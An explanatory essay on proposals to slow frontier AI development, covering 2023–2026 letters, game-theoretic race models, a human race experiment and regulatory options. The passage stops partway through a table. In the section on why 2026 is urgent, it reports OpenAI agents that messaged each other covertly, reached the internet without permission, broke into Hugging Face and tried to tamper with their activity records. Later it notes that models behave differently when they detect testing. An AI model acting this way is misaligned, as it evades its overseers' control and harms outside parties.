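# Regulation and scepticism as ways to slow dangerous AI development, and how competition limits them

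## What does it mean to slow AI down, and what would the time be used for?

Proposals to slow artificial intelligence (AI) aim to limit how fast the most capable AI models improve, usually so that people have time to find and fix the models' dangers. Governments could impose such a limit by law. Distrust among voters, customers and investors could have a similar effect without a law, for instance by blocking new data centres or cutting off funding. Competition works against both, since a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. In 2022 even people who feared AI mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it, but by the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had endorsed some form of slowdown.

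A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models. These frontier developers depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. They use it for capability research, which makes models more powerful; for safety research, which tries to make models do what their developers intend and to detect when they don't; and for serving customers. Nearly every proposal to slow AI aims to slow capability research, and many also aim to increase safety research.

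The debate is urgent in 2026 largely because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do the research that produces stronger models, which then do that research faster. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collected the evidence that this loop has begun. Anthropic reported that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development with people supervising it only in broad terms, and by August that figure had reached 26%.

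Whether the loop would keep accelerating depends on whether added research labour speeds progress up more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Economists measure this balance with r, the returns to research effort. Once AI has taken over all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation. But the same article cites data suggesting that the loop would stall if the compute needed for research experiments grows in proportion to the size of training runs, and nobody yet knows whether it does.

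A fast loop would leave less time for anything that has to happen at human speed. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another.

### Three senses of slowing

"Slowing AI" can mean quite different things. The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, separated three.

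The plainest sense of slowing AI down is less AI progress overall, as would happen if funding for the whole field fell. This would hold back medical tools and safety research along with the dangerous work. Slowing down can also mean moving people and money from work that leads fairly directly to risky systems to other projects, in which case the total amount of AI research need not fall. Grace's third sense is halting certain categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. The length of such a halt depends on how hard safety turns out to be, and it might never end for a system that is unsafe by its nature.

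Most actual proposals mix these. A rule that developers must spend a quarter of their compute on safety research shifts effort, and also slows capability research by taking compute away from it. Grace's wider complaint was that people worried about AI treated a delay that could not last forever as no delay, and a regulation that would not stop every dangerous project as no regulation. She thought this was a bad habit, since real incentives and obstacles are finite. Her complaint seems fair, and it means that any measure should be judged by how much delay it causes and what it delays.

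Another distinction, between a pause and pacing, is central to the debate of 2026. A pause temporarily stops improvements to the most capable models, though customers can keep using existing ones. Pacing limits how fast capability rises without stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing more broadly, as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. This definition includes pauses, and the paper proposes pacing as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Company leaders distinguish the two more sharply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that developers needed to slow down enough to steer safely. His reasons against stopping or pausing, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,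 2026), were the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that it can be built safely.

Pacing can be very mild. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in the thezvi newsletter's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said that most supporters of a slowdown had in mind a temporary one that would leave progress much faster than it was in the summer of 2026. They want to prevent the explosive acceleration that full recursive self-improvement might bring. Critics find this inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the world to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 does not help much if the edge is close, and he wants the car stopped. The comparison holds only if the driver learns nothing on the way. If developers can see the danger coming and brake in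 time, slowing down helps a lot, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether they can.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essay

The demand to slow AI down first reached a wide public in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute replied to critics that the pause would cover only the largest training runs, which regulators could identify by the computation they used, and that six months was too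 short for other countries to catch up.

The labs did not pause. In the autumn of 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This would be a halt in Grace's strict sense, lasting until those conditions were met rather than until a set date. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the more than 50,000 people who signed the call early on included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right.

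At first, most of the pressure to slow AI down came from outside the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a campaign by AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres that lab co-founders and chief scientists increasingly took up. The turning point was "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July 2026 that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed by the end of the first day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

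The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. This was a smaller request than those in earlier letters, and they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of slowing later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause.

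That modesty helps explain the letter's support. thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longstanding critic of the labs, objected there that "emerging risks" could mean either models breaking out of test environments or machines replacing humanity. A rough count on the first day put the signatories at only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, though senior people were heavily represented.

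On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026).

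### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei did not support a pause in 2023. His question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or of serious cyberattacks. He wrote that studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do show the behaviour that worries safety researchers, who can now study it directly.

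Amodei gives two reasons for urgency. One is recursive self-improvement, which he thinks has sped up progress drastically since about the summer of 2026. The other is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. Roughly 1,200 of its AI agents, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Anthropic and other companies found similar, less severe cases of their own. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months (between March and September 2027) a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend), could take over much of the internet. That is a forecast. The incident itself shows a narrower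 but still serious problem, which is that a leading developer failed to contain its own models in a test.

His verdict on 2023 is only partly convincing. It holds for experiments on models, because the models of the time were too weak to teach much about dangerous ones. But the 2023 letter's signatories also wanted time to build regulators, outside auditing, tracking of large pools of compute and liability rules, none of which needed a better model. Three years later the July letter's signatories, including Amodei, wrote that the world still lacked the tools to pace AI. Starting on those tools earlier would have helped, though six months would not have been enough, as the Future of Life Institute itself acknowledged.

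### What the time would buy

The first use of extra time is safety research. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose list thezvi reprints, would spend it on better interpretability (reading what happens inside a model), stronger methods of controlling models that may be untrustworthy, a science of how AI behaviour develops, and close investigation of individual incidents. He would also put a great deal of AI labour into safety research, which makes extra time more valuable later, when the AI systems doing the work are better. One of the objections to slowing that Grace collected in 2022 is similar. It says that if safety work goes best just before dangerous AI arrives, the right plan may be to get close and then stop. That plan requires developers to know when they are close and to be able to stop.

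People disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that getting the risk very small would take many years, and wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while the United States tries to negotiate with China. The two estimates reflect different guesses, not measurements, of how hard it is to align an AI more capable than the people checking it.

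Researchers could also use the extra time to gather evidence about the dangers. Nobody can say with confidence what r is, or whether compute will hold back self-improvement. Delay alone will not answer these questions, because much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies, which use their newest models internally first. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring developers to report how far they have automated their research, how fast their models improve and how they oversee them.

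Such evidence also matters for the remaining purpose of a slowdown, which is to give the public time to decide. The 2023 letter objected to leaving choices about humanity's future to "unelected tech leaders". Amodei, himself a tech leader, agrees that society must have a say and needs time to deliberate. A slower pace would allow that deliberation but not ensure it. Legislators could let an extra year pass without acting, just as companies could spend it on products.

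### Two kinds of scepticism

People called AI sceptics may hold either of two different views. Some distrust AI, believing that it or its makers will do harm or bring little benefit. Others doubt the danger, believing that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated or premature.

Distrust tends to push policy towards restriction. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to go public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in August 2026 and told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, reminding them that their companies had promised to do so if they could not make their models safe.

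Doubt about the danger weakens the case for slowing down, since limiting capability research has drawbacks and little purpose if catastrophe is unlikely. When Amodei published his September essay, The Times of Israel reported President Trump's view that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. Often, people doubt that the technology will advance much more than they doubt its risks. thezvi notes that many opponents of pacing expect so little further progress that what they call fast is slower than what the letter's signatories would accept as a slowdown.

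The same person may think that AI companies damage jobs and communities and that their talk of superintelligence is advertising. That person might campaign against a data centre but have no interest in a law on recursive self-improvement. People who distrust a company also have a reason to discount its warnings about a product it sells. Some critics dismissed the July letter as a bid for profit on those grounds.

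## Why do competing developers go faster than each thinks wise?

A company whose leaders want a slowdown can still have reason to race, because if it stopped racing, its rivals would carry on and much of the danger would remain. Economists and game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have built several models of this problem, which differ on how strong the pressure to race is and what would relieve it.

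### When cutting corners pays

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race between two firms to dominate some field through AI. The race is W steps long, and in each round a firm works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs the firm c and moves it one step forward. Unsafe work avoids that cost and moves the firm s steps, where s is greater than 1, so the firm can finish in only W/s rounds. Each round brings some income from the market. The firm that finishes first also wins a large prize B, and firms that finish together split it. A firm that always works unsafely has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings.

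In a short race, the prize is much larger than the income from each round or the cost of safety, so only s and p matter. If both firms work safely, each gets half the prize after W rounds, or B/2W per round. If both work unsafely, they finish s times as fast, so the prize per round is s times as large, but each firm keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Both firms are therefore better off working safely when (1 − p)s < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s.

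That condition determines what would be best for the two firms together, which may differ from what they do. Han and colleagues assume that firms tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, and work out which strategy spreads more easily when a firm is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe firm gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe firm gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. On average, the unsafe firm's share is three times as large, and it also collects s times as fast, though again only with probability 1 − p. Safe work therefore spreads only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

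If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work (s = 1.5), the first boundary is 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33 and the second is 1 − 1/4.5 = 0.78, as Han and colleagues report. The table shows each firm's expected payoff per round if the prize is worth 100 per round at the safe speed.

| Chance of disaster (p) | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe firm against a safe one | Safe firm against an unsafe one | What happens |
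|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 | Firms work unsafely, and both earn more that way |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 | Firms work unsafely, though both would earn more by working safely |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 | Firms work safely, and both earn more that way |

In the middle row, each firm gets 50 if both are safe and 30 if both cut corners, so both would be better off safe. But either firm can raise its 50 to 60 by cutting corners, and it gets nothing if it stays safe while its rival doesn't. Once p is above about 0.67, a firm no longer gains by cutting corners against a safe rival. Unsafe work still spreads until p reaches 0.78, but only because each firm fears losing everything if it stays safe and its rival doesn't.

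More competitors make this worse. With five firms, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94 because a larger group is more likely to include at least one firm that cuts corners and wins. The lower boundary stays at 0.33.

In a long race, the final prize is far off and the income from each round matters most, so the choice between safe and unsafe work depends on the cost of safety rather than on speed. Suppose two firms share an income of 4 per round, safety costs 1 and nobody monitors them. Both firms then earn more by working unsafely whenever p, the risk of disaster from unsafe work, is below 0.5. But firms that start safely and then copy their rival's last move can hold out against unsafe ones once p is above 0.25. Between those two values, firms are more careful than their joint interest requires, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking there. A regulator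 would therefore need to know which kind of race it faces. The AI race is a short one if recursive self-improvement could soon give one company a decisive lead, but nobody has established that it could.

### Why punishing all unsafe work can backfire

A penalty heavy enough to force both firms to work safely would cut each firm's earnings from 60 to 50 in the top row of the table, but raise them from 30 to 50 in the middle row. A regulator therefore cannot tell whether the penalty helps without knowing whether p is 0.2 or 0.6, and there is little data on p early in a technology's life.

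*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added punishments and rewards to the race. Punishment slowed unsafe firms under some conditions but held back useful innovation under others. Rewards for safe work did not hold back useful innovation. A follow-up, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), proposed letting firms choose whether to pledge to work safely and sanctioning only those that broke a pledge. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compared the schemes. Unconditional sanctions reduced both harmful and beneficial unsafe work, while sanctions on broken pledges largely avoided reducing the beneficial kind.

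"Social welfare" in these models means the average earnings of the firms in the race. A 20% chance of disaster looks acceptable in the table only because the disaster destroys nothing except the earnings of the firm that caused it. Han and colleagues also tried disasters that hit the other racers, and the boundaries for short races did not move. But they left out harm to everyone outside the race, and including it would shrink the region in which unsafe work is best. The warning about over-regulation therefore applies better to risks that fall mainly on a developer, such as a failed product, than to a catastrophe that kills bystanders.

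### What a month of delay is worth

Han and colleagues gave their firms two ways of working, whereas *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets developers choose how fast to go, so the pace they choose can be compared with the pace they would prefer for everyone. The model runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their compute between capability research, safety research (fixed at 5%) and customers. Reaching the end point early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

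Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also exposes people to each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's baseline, an extra year of learning cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, which is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard added up over the whole period). A cumulative hazard of H corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance of catastrophe is a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. If the value of a month is 8%, one more month of delay lowers that to about 1.31.

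A company should accept another month of delay if the month is worth more than it costs. If a common rule sets the same pace for all three companies, they arrive together whatever the pace, so delay does not change anyone's chance of winning. The only cost of delay is then that profits come later, and Gan puts that cost at 0.25% a month. The companies would want to keep slowing until another month was worth no more than that.

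For a company racing two rivals, a month's delay still costs 0.25% in later profits, but it also costs 2.5% in lower odds of winning the prize, for a total of 2.75%. The company also counts only a third of the benefit from reducing the hazard, because the rest goes to its rivals. The total benefit of a month's delay must therefore be three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before the company will wait. That is 33 times the threshold under a common rule. In general, the threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of later profits, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

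| Situation in Gan's baseline | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, cutting research to almost nothing delays arrival only from 18 months to 69. This is because compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually supports a lot of research, and because research has diminishing returns to compute. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months.

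A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If a single company slows to the 0.06% pace, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves, though it would still be enormously valuable if the numbers were right. But by Gan's formula, the company's own chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%, which few boards would accept. A promise by all three companies to slow down would not hold without enforcement either, because each could gain by speeding up again.

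Safety requirements that don't limit speed have a similar problem. When Gan raised every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the companies raced harder, putting all the remaining 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe still fell, to 54%, but a common rule with the same safety share would have cut it to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026 to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race, because companies promised safety audits but no limits on pace.

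Companies also race harder when there are more of them. In the model's baseline, two racing companies put 11% of their compute into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four companies put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance.

Gan's most surprising result is that open source, where every company publishes its capability findings at once, slows companies in the model to the pace of the common rule. Rivals learn whatever a company learns, so speed no longer improves its odds of winning. Ignoring part of the danger also no longer makes companies go faster. A racing company gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the added danger. When findings are shared, its research brings the common arrival date forward by only a third as much, so the benefit shrinks in the same proportion as the danger it counts.

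This is fragile as policy advice. A company that published late or kept some research private would get its head start back, so somebody would have to enforce complete and immediate publication. Findings published at home would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Gan models only the danger that AI escapes its developers' control, not the danger that criminals or hostile states use what the companies publish.

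### How much depends on Gan's inputs

These figures all rest on judgment or assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who chose both by judgment. Gan also assumed that racing companies would put half their compute into capability research, and set the strength of commercial rivalry in the model to produce that result. The model therefore calculates how strong the rivalry must be to explain a race of that speed, given its other assumptions, but it cannot prove that rivalry makes companies race.

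The results depend most on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If racing at full speed carries a 25% chance instead of the baseline 75%, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, to 3.8%, instead of by 69 points. The contest for the prize also explains less of the gap in risk, 44% instead of 65%. Gan calculates these shares by removing the contest and the ignored hazard in both possible orders and averaging the results.

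Below about 12%, impatience and the ignored hazard are enough to make companies exceed the assumed speed, even without a prize for arriving first. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume an all-out race, so they should be lower than Gan's figure, but they are low enough that the baseline may not hold.

Lengthening the race matters less than shortening it. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months, a common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4%. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, companies don't settle on 50% research, however strong the contest is. If Gan keeps the contest as strong as in the baseline, they race at the 95% maximum instead.

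The case for slowing also depends on safety researchers learning something useful during the delay. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the world's exposure to dangerous models, so racing companies would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require them to. People who think the safety of advanced AI cannot be worked out in advance should therefore find Gan's figure of 69 months unconvincing, however much they worry about the race.

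### Does a worse catastrophe slow the race?

In Gan's model, a company takes into account part of the danger it creates. Tan (2026) is more pessimistic, claiming in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race.

Tan considers two players who are about to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Deploying costs I. With probability a the AI is safe, and whoever deployed first wins a prize V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe and each player loses D, including the one who held back. The player who deploys first can expect aV − (1 − a)D − I. If the winner takes everything, the player who comes second can expect −(1 − a)D. The loss from catastrophe is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a player compares them, and deploying first is better whenever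 aV is greater than I.

If I is 10, D is 100 and a is one half, a player prefers deploying first to coming second as soon as V exceeds 20. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 120, because the prize must also make up for an expected loss of 50 from catastrophe. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the region stretches from 20 to 1,020. The greater harm lowers the expected value of deployment but does not make players any less likely to deploy. Tan infers that "warning shots", disasters small enough to survive, would not deter the players unless governments responded by changing the payoffs.

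The algebra is right, but it assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys anyway at the same risk. Under that assumption, waiting cannot prevent the catastrophe, so its size gives no reason to wait.

If there is instead some chance w that the rival would also hold back, leaving both players as they were, a player deploys only if aV is greater than I + w(1 − a)D. The catastrophe then affects the decision again. With the first set of numbers and an even chance that the rival waits, the threshold rises from 20 to 70. With the larger catastrophe, a 10% chance that the rival waits is enough to raise it to 120. A worse catastrophe therefore makes waiting sensible even when the rival is less likely to wait.

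Tan makes a similar point when contrasting AGI with nuclear weapons. A country that refrains from a first nuclear strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to strike. Tan argues that the AGI race, by contrast, is already under way and each side must take the other's acceleration as given. This is a claim about what rivals believe, so it can't be proved mathematically, and it may hold for some pairs of rivals but not others.

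The other half of the assumption is that every player's AI is equally risky, and dropping it can make the race worse or better. If a player thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance, then with D at 100 its threshold for deploying falls from 20 to zero. Tan calls this extra motive to deploy the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the people most afraid of catastrophe may race hardest if they trust themselves more than their competitors. But the same term slows a player who expects the rival's AI to be safer, for instance because the rival would deploy later and use the time for safety research.

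Gan's account seems closer to the situation of companies still developing their models. Each runs its own risky training and testing, so a company that slows down removes some danger, even if it considers only part of that benefit when deciding. Tan's account fits a final moment when somebody is certain to deploy and the only question is who. It is a useful warning about what happens once competitors believe they have reached that moment.

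### People in a simulated race

All these models assume that decision-makers respond to payoffs in a particular way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave by having pairs of online participants play competing technology companies. The analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

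In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately. Two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When one player was safe and the other unsafe, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen it in every round, and proportionally lower for one who had chosen it in only some.

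People played about as safely when constant risk-taking meant a 90% chance of losing their winnings as when it meant a 60% chance, although the experimenters had preregistered a prediction that they would play more safely at 90%. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time, and the groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. A separate test of people's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. In a third group, added later with a maximum risk of 10%, the share of unsafe choices was 64%, about a third of a standard deviation higher than in the others. So people did respond to risk, but weakly, and most choices were unsafe even in the 90% group.

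The rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a player would choose unsafely. In the simpler statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had played unsafely. In the fullest model, they were about 1.8 times as high if the player's own last move had been safe. Some of this may come from differences between pairs, since two people who both like unsafe play will seem to be copying each other. When the experimenters allowed for such differences, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

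The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. In the fullest model, after both players had chosen safely, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). The effect was not significant without a control for the player's first move, and in the simpler models, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their registered predictions had failed. They also kept the competition the same in every group, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without a rival.

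The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that unsafe conduct provokes more unsafe conduct, but very little to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. It also involved small sums, and setbacks hurt only the person who took the risk. Company directors face much larger stakes, and have colleagues, lawyers and regulators to restrain them.

### How companies have behaved

The public record partly fits the models. Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed limits that would bind their competitors as well as themselves, which is what the companies in Gan's model would want. But a company that wanted to protect its lead would also favour limits on everyone, so we can't infer from these endorsements which motive the three had.

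AI company leaders have also given the danger of someone else's AI as a reason to build their own, which is a sign of the saviour premium. Tan cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic had to be at the frontier to gain leverage over the industry's safety standards, and Musk's explanation that he founded xAI to counter what he saw as misaligned AI from OpenAI and Google. Altman has defended American leadership in AGI as the only protection against authoritarian alternatives.

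Tan cites events from 2024 as evidence that competition erodes safety work. In May, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very advanced AI under control, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Safety researchers who left leading AI companies that year complained that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. These events fit the models, but Tan relies on press accounts, and a company can close a team because of an internal dispute as well as pressure from rivals.

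Written safety commitments would provide a sharper test. If the models are right, companies should weaken these commitments when a competitor catches up or drops its own safeguards, and some should name the competitor as the reason. The resignations and reorganisation of 2024 don't show whether companies did this in 2025 and 2026. Even if a company openly blamed its rivals, that would not quite prove that competition was the cause, because the company could be using them as an excuse to drop a burdensome commitment.

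## Which rules would slow development, and how does each work?

A rule that applies to every company relieves the pressure to race only if it limits the work that makes models stronger, and many rules don't. For example, a company that is banned from releasing a model can still use it internally to help build the next one. Rules also differ in what an inspector would need to see to confirm that a company is complying, and without such checks no company would hold back for long.

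Three sets of proposals from the second half of 2026 cover most of the range of rules that would slow development. In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, set out four options for the US government. On 30 November, Amodei outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in each company (which he had proposed in September), a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. A week later, California lawmakers introduced a group of bills, including SB 27, which would limit the pace of research directly.

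*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce several of these rules. The table uses that list for compute floors, the waiting period, the risk ceiling and the two kinds of pause. The other entries follow from how each rule works.

| Rule | Does it slow building or only release? | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk assessment | Neither directly | Whether the document matches what the company knows |
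| Outside testing with power to block release | Release | What the model can do, and how it behaves when it is not in a test |
| Liability for harm | Either, through fear of damages | Who caused the harm and how careful they were |
| Compute floors for customers and safety research | Building | How the company classifies its compute, and its published safety research |
| Cap on research compute | Building | How the company classifies its compute |
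| Waiting period | Building | Which model capability research uses |
| Risk ceiling | Both | The hazard itself, as outside assessors judge it |
| Pause with all compute serving customers | Building | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Pause with research compute moved to safety | Building | That capability research has stopped and that safety compute does safety research |
| Ban above a threshold | Building | The compute used in each training run, or the model's capabilities |

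### Reports, tests and liability

A law that requires published risk assessments makes a developer describe the dangers of its models and what it does about them. It doesn't directly restrict what the developer does, and the developer can comply by writing down its existing practice. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is one such law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill took "a very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. An assessment could still cause delay if it gave customers or courts a reason to act, or if the law required it before a company used a model internally. An assessment required only at commercial release comes too late to affect research the model has already helped with.

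AB 1, one of the California bills of December 2026, would strengthen SB 53 by adding embedded evaluators and actual enforcement, according to *RTFB*, a close reading in the thezvi newsletter (Mowshowitz, 2026). The bill would also add recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks that developers must address. Evaluators inside a company can see a model before its release and compare the company's claims with its records. Stricter rules would need inspectors with that kind of access, though the evaluators themselves would not limit how fast companies develop AI.

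Testing has more force when a regulator can block a model that fails. US Senate negotiators discussed such a power in September 2026. Their draft would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under the duty of care, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that Democratic control of Congress from January might revive it.

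The power to block a model's release slows development mainly by threatening revenue, since a company has less reason to build a model it may not be able to sell. But the company can keep a blocked model for its own researchers, and may even give them the chips it would have used to serve customers. A check before release would also have come too late to stop the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they escaped during testing. Amodei's outline would also let the government block risky training.

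A model might pass a test without being safe, even if its developer did not try to cheat. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that the most capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes through carelessness, and the prospect of paying should make it careful beforehand. This can affect the building of AI as well as its release. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. A court doesn't need the power to inspect research in advance, but it does need records of what the company knew and did.

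The easiest way for a company to respond to liability is to buy insurance, document every precaution and continue at the same speed. Liability is also weakest against the largest harms. A company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $5 trillion of damage, so the threat of damages makes it take into account at most a tenth of the loss, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wants regulation in addition to liability. He would hold companies responsible for failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

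### Floors and caps on compute

The most direct rules limit how much compute developers can use for capability research. Lifland and colleagues propose requiring a developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research.

The table shows what this would do to every 100 units of compute at Gan's baseline developer. The last column uses Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so a company needs four times the research compute to double its research speed.

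| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Speed of capability research at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
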